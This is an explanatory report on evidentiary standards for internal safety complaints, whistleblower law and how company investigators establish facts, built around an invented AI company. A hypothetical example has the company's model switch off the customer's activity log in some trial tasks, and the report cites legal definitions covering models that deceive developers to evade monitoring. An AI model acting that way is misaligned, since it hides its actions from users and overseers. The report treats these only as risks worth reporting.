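# Evidentiary standards for internal safety escalation in technology companies

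## What an internal safety report must show, and to whom

Internal escalation means taking a concern past one's own team or manager to someone inside the company with the power to act on it. In a technology company, the concern may be that a product could hurt people, or that someone, possibly very senior, has broken a rule or misled the board. The people who receive the report must decide how much proof they require before acting. Evidentiary standards are the written or customary rules they use to decide.

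American law specifies who must be prepared to receive some of these reports. *§ 240.10A-3 Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a rule in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, requires a listed company's audit committee to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting and for letting employees raise such concerns anonymously. The audit committee is a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors. The rule covers accounting complaints, not warnings that a product is dangerous, and it does not specify how much evidence a complaint needs. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) noted that legislators, regulators and commentators had all addressed how to set up the complaint channel, but none had explained what a committee must do with a complaint once it arrived.

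ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary guideline from the international standards body, is broader in scope. It is meant for organizations of any kind and divides the handling of a report into receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and closing the case.

### The path of a report

Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI model that carries out tasks on customers' computers. In March the vice president for product tells the board that an outside firm has finished testing the next model for misuse. The engineer who manages the firm's contract has just received its final invoice, which lists four tests, although the plan had ten.

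If the contract manager raises this, he is the reporter, and the vice president is the subject of the report. A reporter usually starts with his own manager, but here that manager works for the vice president, so the contract manager goes to the ethics or compliance office instead, perhaps through a hotline run by an outside company. He can give his name openly, give it in confidence, or withhold it. Anonymity protects him, but it makes it harder to ask him follow-up questions, and the few people who have seen the invoice may guess who he is anyway.

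The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports, which decides whether each one gets an investigation, by whom and how soon. A compliance officer normally does this, often with the legal department. At Larkfield, the vice president should not do it. ISO suggests weighing how likely the wrongdoing is and how badly it could hurt people or the organization, and it includes preliminary protective steps in triage. When American prosecutors decide how to treat a company that has broken the law, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has them ask how the company chooses which complaints merit investigation, who conducts the investigation, and who makes that choice.

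The investigator may be an employee or an outsider. The Association of Workplace Investigators' *Guiding Principles* call for someone impartial and warn that an in-house investigator's place in the hierarchy can compromise the investigation, or appear to. The investigator collects documents, interviews witnesses, and lets both the reporter and the subject respond to what others have said about them. The employer sets the scope, so if Larkfield hires an investigator to find out whether the board received a false statement, that investigator has no mandate to examine whether the model is safe.

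At the end, the investigator finds whether the complaint is substantiated, meaning correct at least in part. This finding is separate from the decision about what to do, and under the Association's principles, investigators recommend discipline only if the employer asks them to. A manager and the personnel department might make the decision for a junior employee. The chief executive would more likely make it for a vice president, and the board must make it for the chief executive because the board has ultimate responsibility for the company. The company's lawyers advise throughout, but they represent the company, not the contract manager or the vice president.

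The SEC (2012), the American securities regulator, sets out the full reporting path for lawyers who represent public companies before it. They must report evidence of a serious legal violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must inquire and, if they conclude that there was no violation, tell the lawyer why. A lawyer who gets no adequate answer within a reasonable time must report to the audit committee or other directors, and may go straight to them if reporting to the executives would be futile. Some commenters wanted an assurance from the chief legal officer to be enough to end the matter. The SEC refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2003) that the officer could then reply that there was no violation without investigating.

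Under this rule, a lawyer takes the concern to the next level because the response from the level below was poor, even if the evidence is no stronger. An engineer has no such rule and can rely only on whatever procedure the company has chosen to write.

### The ladder of standards

The IFoA, the British actuaries' professional body, defines a standard of proof for its disciplinary panels as the level of certainty needed to establish that something happened. Four levels matter inside companies, and the contract manager's complaint can illustrate all of them. The claim that the board heard something false is easy to confuse with the claim that the vice president knew it was false. The examples concern the vice president's knowledge, which is harder to prove.

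- Suspicion rests on a specific fact that needs explaining. The invoice lists four tests, the plan lists ten, and the vice president has told the board that the work is done.
- A reasonable belief is one that the reporter actually holds and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge and training could hold. The contract manager finds that the vice president received a copy of the invoice the day before the board meeting, and concludes that the misstatement was deliberate. He may be wrong, since the vice president may never have opened it.
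- Preponderance of the evidence means more likely true than not, or in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, "more than 50% likely". The investigator learns that the vice president discussed the invoice with a colleague that same afternoon. The vice president remembers the conversation differently, but the colleague's account fits the calendar and the vice president's does not.
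- Clear and convincing evidence is well above that and still below the criminal standard. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for American juries, describes it as a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". The investigator finds a message that the vice president sent that night: six tests outstanding, leave it off the slides.

Reasonable belief does not quite fit in this list because it describes what one person could sensibly think from their position, without access to the vice president's messages or a chance to hear the other side. Preponderance describes the evidence after somebody has gathered it and heard both sides, so a report can be reasonable and still fail to meet that standard.

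Preponderance of the evidence is the usual standard for findings in workplace investigations. SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, has circulated training slides that call it the appropriate and uniform standard. The standard is less mechanical than the shorthand "51 percent" suggests. According to one country chapter in Chambers' legal guide *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), an investigator must be genuinely satisfied by the quality of the evidence, not just marginally more persuaded one way than the other.

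The burden of proof, as distinct from the amount of proof required, determines who must supply the evidence and who loses the argument if it is not supplied. Lawyers disagree about who carries this burden inside a company. One chapter of the Chambers guide puts it on the person who complains, and another puts it on the employer. In the American chapter, Mesco, Ayers and colleagues (2026) write that private workplaces generally have no formal burden of proof, and that the employer weighs the available evidence and must reach a reasonable decision in good faith. Research institutions have a firmer rule. Under the US rules explained in *Question and Answers*, from the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the institution must prove misconduct, and must weigh any credible evidence of honest error when deciding whether it has done so.

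Larkfield can search the vice president's messages, but the contract manager cannot. If the company expects him to prove his case before it investigates, no one will examine the best evidence.

Corroboration and contemporaneous records are especially important in these disputes. Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. An email from the testing firm confirming the invoice is weak corroboration, because the same clerical error at the firm could have caused both. Larkfield's own access logs showing that the firm used the model on only four days would be much stronger. Five colleagues who heard the story from the contract manager add no corroboration. A contemporaneous record is a note, message or log made when the event happened. It is useful because it was made before the writer's memory could change, and usually before the writer knew there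 would be a dispute, although it can still be mistaken or self-serving.

### Enough for which decision

People at a company often argue about whether there is "enough evidence" while having different decisions in mind.

Protecting the reporter from retaliation requires the least evidence. ISO includes reasonable belief in its definition of a whistleblower, and many statutes use a similar standard. The contract manager should keep his job even if the vice president turns out to be innocent.

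Opening an inquiry also requires little evidence. *Applying the burden of proof*, a guide from the British law firm Forsters, sets the threshold at a "case to answer", meaning that a reasonable person looking at the available evidence would think the matter worth examining more closely. A written complaint or some emails might be enough. The SEC's threshold for lawyers is higher and more awkward. It requires credible evidence on which it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is "reasonably likely". While the rule was in draft, the law professor Richard Painter proposed a more graduated standard, which the Federal Register records. Evidence of a possible violation would go to the chief legal officer, evidence of a likely one would go to the board, and evidence that a violation was highly likely or nearly certain would require the lawyer to withdraw publicly.

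An interim measure is a reversible step taken before the facts are settled, such as delaying a launch or preserving records. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) says its panels need sufficient prima facie evidence (evidence that would support the allegation if nobody rebutted it) and an allegation serious enough to warrant the step. They must also consider the effect on the accused and the protection of the public. At Larkfield, suspicion justifies copying the vice president's messages to a secure server because this imposes almost no burden, but suspending the vice president would require much more evidence.

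Disciplining someone requires a finding, usually based on a preponderance of the evidence, and some employers require stronger evidence for more severe penalties. In a case summary, the United Nations notes that its appeals tribunal requires clear and convincing evidence when a staff member could lose their job, and that a preponderance could arguably support a lighter sanction.

Stopping a launch does not fit on the ladder in the same way, because a launch can be stopped even if no one did anything wrong. Larkfield's board could postpone the model after learning that six tests are missing, without ever determining what the vice president knew.

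A board can generally remove a chief executive without proving misconduct, because losing confidence is reason enough. But the directors have to persuade one another, and later the staff and the investors, and the people who would normally investigate all report to the person under suspicion. A board that depends on the chief executive's staff for its facts will struggle to apply any evidentiary standard, so it matters that federal rules in the eCFR give a listed company's audit committee the authority to hire its own lawyers and advisers.

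### What happened and what might happen

The contract manager has a conduct concern, a claim that someone broke a law, a policy or a duty of honesty. Now suppose a tester at Larkfield runs the same model through 200 trial tasks and finds that in three it switched off the log that lets customers see what it has done. The model has passed every test Larkfield requires, and no policy mentions the log. The tester has a risk concern, a claim that a product or AI model may cause serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

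Both reports would meet ISO's definition of wrongdoing, which covers future harm as well as acts and omissions that create a risk to public safety. But the Association of Workplace Investigators describes an impartial investigation as a way to determine what happened when people dispute it, and treats a conflict over key facts as a common reason to start one. At Larkfield, everyone agrees on what happened in the three runs. The vice president thinks they are a quirk and the tester thinks they are a warning, and interviews will not show who is right.

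The log stopped recording in three of 200 trial runs, or 1.5 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 percent. More runs might narrow that range. If customers start 100,000 tasks a day and the 1.5 percent rate holds, the log will stop recording 1,500 times a day. Whether that harms anyone depends on what the model does during those gaps, and the trial provides little evidence about that.

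Preponderance still works for the factual parts of such a claim, such as whether the model switched off the log. It works badly for the conclusion, because a launch that will probably go fine may still be worth postponing if the chance of disaster is one in twenty. An executive who asks the tester to show that harm is more likely than not is judging a hazard by a standard that makes sense for disputes about wrongdoing.

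Some AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have procedures meant for concerns like the tester's. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring a safety case before launch shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to launch, so the tester only has to find a weakness in their evidence.

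The two sorts of concern also overlap. If the vice president reads the tester's memo and then tells the board that the model has no known problems, the tester has a conduct concern as well. The contract manager's complaint about honesty is partly about risk, since nobody knows what the six missing tests would have found.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show what makes an internal safety report credible. Statutes and court decisions establish what an employee must believe to keep legal protection, but a legally protected belief may still not persuade a manager. Professional investigators have written a lot about weighing testimony and documents. Their guidance rests on experience, and they seldom learn for certain whether a finding was right. Theorists can work out how the threshold of evidence should change with the harm from each kind of mistake, but they need probabilities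 that people in a real dispute often disagree about.

Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as whether the reporter gave a name, but they use invented reports and participants with nothing to lose. Hotline records cover many real reports, but they contain what companies concluded, which may differ from the truth, and they omit everyone who kept quiet. Case histories of engineers' warnings and of complaints about chief executives preserve the actual memos and the order of events, but mostly for cases that ended badly, because public inquiries rarely examine warnings that weren't followed by harm.

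Tests of AI models show how a model behaved under test conditions, and predicting how it will behave in use requires a further argument. The labs' published procedures are promises, and disputes at the labs come closest to testing whether the labs keep them. Outsiders often know about these disputes only through accounts from one side.

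## What the law asks of an employee who reports

Suppose Larkfield fires the tester two weeks after she sends the vice president her memo about the log. If she sues, the court will look at what she believed when she wrote the memo, whether someone in her position had good grounds to believe it, and whether the memo contributed to the firing. It won't decide whether the model is dangerous.

Whistleblower laws require fairly little proof from an employee who reports, but they are much stricter about the subject of the report. Most protect reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, so an employee can have excellent evidence of a danger that none of these laws covers.

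### Belief, and what it must be about

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Section 806 protects employees of listed American companies who report conduct they "reasonably believe" to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The report can go to a supervisor or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate the misconduct.

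The leading interpretation is *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), from the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases. Two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported colleagues for recording false clinical data. The Board divided reasonable belief into two tests. The subjective test is whether the employee actually believed the conduct was a listed violation, and the objective test is whether a reasonable person with the same training and knowledge could have believed it. The employee doesn't have to prove fraud, and can report a violation that hasn't happened yet but seems likely to. The Board also dropped the requirement, common in earlier decisions, that a report relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed violation.

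Courts can hold employees with relevant training to a higher standard when they report a concern. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), a federal appeals court judged an accountant's belief by what an accounting expert would have thought, and she lost. By the same logic, a machine-learning engineer who misreads a routine test result may fare worse than a salesperson who makes the same mistake.

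For safety concerns, the subject matter is the bigger obstacle. The employee in *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014) worked on fire safety and complained that a colleague was allowing designs to be marked as approved without proper review. He lost because he had not shown why a reasonable person would see that lapse as shareholder fraud.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states implement through their own laws, covers many more areas, including product safety and data protection. The reporter needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when reported and fell within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicion of a breach that is very likely to occur is enough, and the reporter's motive is irrelevant. But the report must concern an actual or potential breach of EU law.

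American law protects federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a rule. To be reasonable, the belief must be one that a disinterested observer could reach, knowing what the employee knew or could readily have found out.

Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that short staffing had made parks and parkways less safe. In 2008, the federal appeals court hearing her case said that whether a reported danger qualifies for whistleblower protection depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. A danger that could arise only in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. In 2010 the court held that the danger Chambers had disclosed did qualify. It helped that she had cited a specific parkway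 where accidents had risen and two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four.

An engineer at a private AI lab can't use the federal employees' law, but legislators have borrowed its wording. The debate over AI whistleblowing is largely about how closely to follow it.

### California's SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. Employees' reports are one source of that evidence. California was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026.

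The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

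- A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.
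- The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Under the last definition, a compliance officer whose job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents may not be a covered employee, and the officer usually has no authority over the tester. If the tester sends her memo only to that officer, it may not be protected. To be sure of protection, she should also send it to her manager or the head of safety.

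Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee may use it if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or violation of the same kind, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees with reasonable cause for that belief. If the company works out who wrote a report and retaliates, an employee whose fear was sincere but poorly founded could therefore lose a retaliation case.

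Reports of a violation of the act are much easier to protect because they don't have to meet a casualty threshold. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), Kodama and Chen's guide for lab staff, explains that an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law. So Larkfield's contract manager, who is probably not a covered employee under the act, could still report under section 1102.5 that the company had published a false account of its testing. It is less clear whether the act covers a lie told only to the board, because it addresses statements by the developer, and here the people misled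 are the developer's own directors.

### The September amendments

According to a December 2025 report in San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and legislators narrowed the list in the first week of September, shortly before passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, includes the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. The governor had commissioned that report, and the bill's author said he had based the bill on it.

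Critics objected to both the short list of people and the high threshold of harm. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk would cause that much damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, called the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicted long litigation over what they mean. She also noted that the act doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages, which other whistleblower laws usually provide.

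Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against the companies, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the act a bold step because it protects reports of unsafe practices that may be legal.

The act lets covered employees report a danger from a foreseeable risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. They need reasonable cause for their prediction, but they don't have to prove it. San Francisco Public Press described the act as protecting most reports only after somebody has been hurt, which the text doesn't support. Most of the critical safety incidents on the act's list do involve actual harm, but the list identifies whose job is covered, and those employees manage the *risk* of such incidents.

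The objection to the list of protected people is much stronger. An engineer outside the safety team, or a contractor inside it, may see the same test results but have no protection for reporting the danger. Gandhi offered no figures for how often employees would abuse a broader law. Wiener's claim of novelty is weak because the newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protected people, including contractors, who reported hazards that broke no rule.

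### Other states, Congress and the EU in December 2026

Connecticut and Illinois have followed California. Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026, and large developers there must have anonymous reporting channels by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Connecticut act protects risk staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, as well as anyone who meets the state's existing definition of a whistleblower, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Illinois governor signed a similar law in July 2026, and its whistleblower provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's law. However, employees in California can sue over retaliation, while the Illinois act leaves enforcement to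 the attorney general and rules out private suits.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Employees there rely on the state's general law, Labor Law section 740, which applies the federal employees' standard of a substantial and specific danger to private companies. As a result, a lab employee in New York can report a wider range of dangers than one in California, even though New York's AI law leaves out whistleblowers.

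Congress has three proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress always needs to pass that bill, so the amendment has a better chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) rate Grassley's proposal the strongest in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They say the amendment adds contractors, although Luskin read the original bill as already including them.

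All three were still proposals in August. The defense bill was still before Congress on December 3, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). Whether the amendment becomes law depends on what the final version contains.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the starting date. The directive still does not cover a danger that breaches no duty, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reasonably believes that such a developer skipped the assessment can therefore report it as a breach.

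Labs that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promised not to retaliate against someone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks with "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". The promise applies even if no law was broken, but it doesn't cover a memo to one's own manager.

### Who must prove what after a firing

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that she made a protected report and that it was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

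The difference between the two standards can decide a case. Suppose Larkfield claims that it fired the tester over missed deadlines. She proves that the memo contributed to her firing, and the court thinks it 60 percent likely that Larkfield would have fired her for the deadlines anyway. Larkfield loses, because 60 percent is well short of clear and convincing evidence. Written warnings from before the memo could change the outcome, as could records showing that Larkfield fired a colleague for the same lapses.

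In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee does not have to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's clients and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew it, and UBS fired him soon afterward. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. A manager can therefore break the law without hostility toward the employee if the report helped bring about the firing.

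In February 2025 the appeals court again threw out the verdict in Murray's case, because the judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision. In the majority's view, the report must actually have affected the decision.

The employee has less to prove at this stage under the EU Directive. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on other, justified grounds.

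### Copying company documents

An employee who reports has to show what she knew, and the proof is usually in company files. Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 protect the disclosure of information, but neither expressly lets an employee copy files and take them home. American courts have mostly decided case by case whether employees may do this, and the two best-known decisions come from discrimination suits.

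Kathy Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster, had joined an equal-pay suit against her employer. She gave her lawyers confidential claim files that she kept at home for her work, and the company fired her. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court weighed how she got the documents, whom she gave them to, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. She had obtained the files innocently and shown them only to her lawyers, but the court ruled against her, as the files contained customers' private information and nothing about unequal pay.

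Joyce Quinlan, a personnel executive, copied more than 1,800 pages for her own discrimination suit. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court adopted a similar list of factors. It asked whether the employee came across a document in the ordinary course of work or went looking for it, and why she copied it instead of describing it and having her lawyer demand it in the lawsuit. The court restored a jury verdict in her favor. The jury had been told that the company could fire her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's use of one of them in the case. That protection is limited to employment law. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court let criminal charges proceed against a public employee who had taken files to support her suit.

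Larkfield's contract manager is in a good position by these tests. He received the invoice as part of his job, and if he forwards it to the compliance office, it stays inside the company. If he logged into the vice president's mailbox to look for more, nearly every consideration would go against him. He may reasonably fear that the evidence will disappear, but a dated note of what he saw and where the file is stored will usually let an investigator find it, at much less risk than a private copy.

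When the document contains trade secrets, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers some protection. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade secret law, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A concern that a legal product is risky doesn't qualify, and the act doesn't excuse breaking into files. A court also might not decide early in a case whether the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a judge refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because the facts supporting immunity were not yet before the court.

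The law also limits confidentiality agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) advises companies to check their agreements against the rule, though it notes that the SEC has been enforcing the rule less.

The EU has a clearer rule, under which a reporter is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information reported unless doing so was itself a criminal offense. The Directive's preamble applies this to an employee who copies documents she may lawfully see, or takes them off the premises, even if her contract forbids it. National criminal law still governs hacking and trespass.

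### The tester's memo under three laws

The tester reports in her memo that the model switched off the customer's log in three trial tasks, and she warns that it may do so after launch. In this example, Larkfield is a listed company large enough for SB 53 to apply, and assessing such risks is her job.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives her almost no protection because she has not described fraud, even though her evidence is good and her belief is sincere. Like the fire safety employee at AECOM, she would have to explain how the problem deceives shareholders. She has an argument if Larkfield has told investors that the log records everything and her memo points out that this is false.

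Under SB 53 she is a covered employee, and a model that disables a customer's log is arguably evading its user's control. She still needs reasonable cause to believe that the model's behavior could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Three gaps in a log probably aren't enough, but they might be if she knew that a customer planned to run hospital equipment with the model and could describe how an unlogged error would spread from one ward to the next.

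New York's section 740 suits her best, if she works there, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. If the courts borrowed the three considerations from the Chambers case, timing would favor her because the danger starts at launch, and frequency would too if the log keeps failing at the rate seen in the trial. Her case is weakest on harm, because she doesn't know what the model does while the log is off. If the model had moved money out of a test account in one trial, the danger would be specific enough that New York law would probably protect her, but it would still fall short of California's standard.

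So the most useful thing she can add to the memo is a description of how the defect would lead to harm, with whatever evidence she has for each step. More trials would measure the failure rate more precisely, but the memo doesn't need that precision to meet the standard in any of these laws.

### What the company must do with the report

The rules on retaliation govern how a company treats the reporter. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley does not require an employer to investigate a report, so Larkfield could keep the tester in her job, and even give her a raise, without ever reading her memo.

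The EU Directive generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and tell the person who made it, within three months of the acknowledgment, what they have done or plan to do. The diligence requirement concerns effort, and the Directive does not set how much evidence should lead a company to act.

SB 53 requires a large developer to give monthly updates to anyone who reports through the anonymous channel, covering the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. These duties imply an investigation, but the act sets no standard for how thorough it should be. Connecticut's act goes further, requiring developers to investigate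 reports of catastrophic risk and take immediate action to eliminate dangers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Some of a company's duties and incentives depend on what the report reveals. A California developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. For suspected crimes, Debevoise describes a Justice Department program in which a company can expect prosecutors to decline the case if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets other conditions. Neither the California deadlines nor the federal program would apply to three odd results in a trial.

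The quarterly report is the tester's best chance of getting those results to the board through SB 53. If she uses the channel in early April and Larkfield launches the model in May, the company could lawfully wait until the end of June to show the directors her memo.

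## How company investigators establish facts

None of those laws specifies how Larkfield should find out whether the vice president misled the board. Companies take their methods from non-binding professional guidance. ISO/TS 37008, a companion to ISO's whistleblowing guideline, covers the investigation itself in more detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Internal Investigations of Organizations* (2025). The Association of Workplace Investigators offers a shorter set of principles.

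American companies also prepare for the questions prosecutors will ask if the misconduct turns out to be criminal. The consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance noted in 2026 that the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last updated in September 2024, still guides those questions. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) added a nine-page guidance memo for companies that develop or use AI. The memo creates no new legal duties, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. But companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do and how management learns of incidents. Prosecutors may look favorably on a company that detects misconduct early enough to fix and report it.

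### A complaint that someone can check

The investigator first has to decide whether there is enough to investigate. Under ISO's investigation guidance, that depends on how serious, credible and specific the allegation is. A specific report identifies who did what, when and where. It also explains how the reporter knows and which records would confirm or refute the claim. This one does none of that:

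> Leadership is lying to the board about safety testing. Everybody on the team knows it. Someone needs to look into this before we launch.

The contract manager could report the same concern like this:

> On March 12 the vice president for product told the board that Fenwick, our outside testing firm, had finished its misuse tests on the next model. I wasn't at the meeting, but the statement is on slide 9 of the board presentation, which I received the next day. I manage Fenwick's contract. The plan we signed in January lists ten tests. Fenwick's final invoice, dated March 11, lists four, and Fenwick sent the vice president a copy. I don't know whether the vice president read it, or whether Fenwick ran the other six tests and billed for them separately. Fenwick's test reports and our access logs would show how many it ran. The invoice and the plan are in the contracts folder.

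A vice president who did lie has much more to fear from the second version, even though it contains no accusation of lying. It separates what the contract manager saw from what he doesn't know, and it includes an innocent explanation that an investigator could check in a day.

Investigators should still hear out a reporter who can't supply all this. ISO's guidance advises asking the reporter for more details before deciding whether to investigate fully. Debevoise recommends taking even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless complaint may contain one legitimate concern. For the tester's risk concern, the essential details are the model version, the task and the settings, which someone else would need to repeat her trials.

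### Before the first interview

The law firm Cravath recommends that one person or team oversee every complaint, however it arrives. The investigator must have had no part in the events. The attorneys Carrera and Bondarchuk (2025) would also exclude anyone who advises the organization or litigates for it. At Larkfield, their standard would exclude the in-house lawyer who reviewed the board slides. If the managers who would normally appoint the investigator have a conflict of interest, ISO's guidance is that someone one level above them should make the appointment.

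The company and the investigator then agree on the scope, which is the set of questions the investigation should answer. Larkfield might ask whether the statement to the board was false and whether the vice president knew it. Suppose the investigator then learns that the vice president also misdescribed the tests of an earlier model. Under ISO's guidance, the scope should change to cover the new violation, and the team should document the change. Under the Association of Workplace Investigators' principles, the investigator tells the employer, who decides what to do. ISO's approach is safer when the employer would rather not learn about further violations.

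The company preserves records before anyone tells the vice president about the complaint. The IT department turns off automatic deletion and copies mailboxes, chats and access logs. ISO's guidance lets investigators copy a work computer over the network without its user's knowledge, and advises them to find out early whether any key witness is leaving. It also suggests banning employees under investigation from resigning, which employment law in many countries would not allow.

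Messages on personal phones are harder to secure. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask which messaging apps employees use for business, what deletion settings they can choose, and what happens to employees who refuse the company access. If a company doesn't consider these questions until after a complaint, the messages may already be gone.

Investigators usually read the main documents before they question the subject. ISO's guidance suggests narrowing a large collection by search terms and dates, but search terms can miss the best evidence. At Larkfield, the vice president wrote that six tests were outstanding and to leave it off the slides, but didn't mention Fenwick or the invoice. A search for "Fenwick" or "invoice" would miss that message, but an investigator who read everything the vice president sent the night before the board meeting would find it.

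### Originals, copies and second-hand accounts

A screenshot of that message would show the words but omit most of the metadata, the stored information about who created a file or message, when, and who received it. Anyone can also crop or edit a screenshot. Larkfield's server should have the original, with the rest of the conversation. The screenshot still helps the investigator find the original, and it may be the only trace left if the sender deletes the message.

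Metadata can also be misleading. Copying a file to another drive can give it a new creation date, so a reporter who gathers evidence into one folder may damage it. Forensic specialists avoid this by copying the whole drive and calculating a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the copy. They also keep a chain of custody, a log of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the specialist copied it, but the file could already have been a forgery.

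ISO's guidance advises treating every investigation as if it will end up in court. Most complaints never need that much care, but a custody log is hard to reconstruct later if one does.

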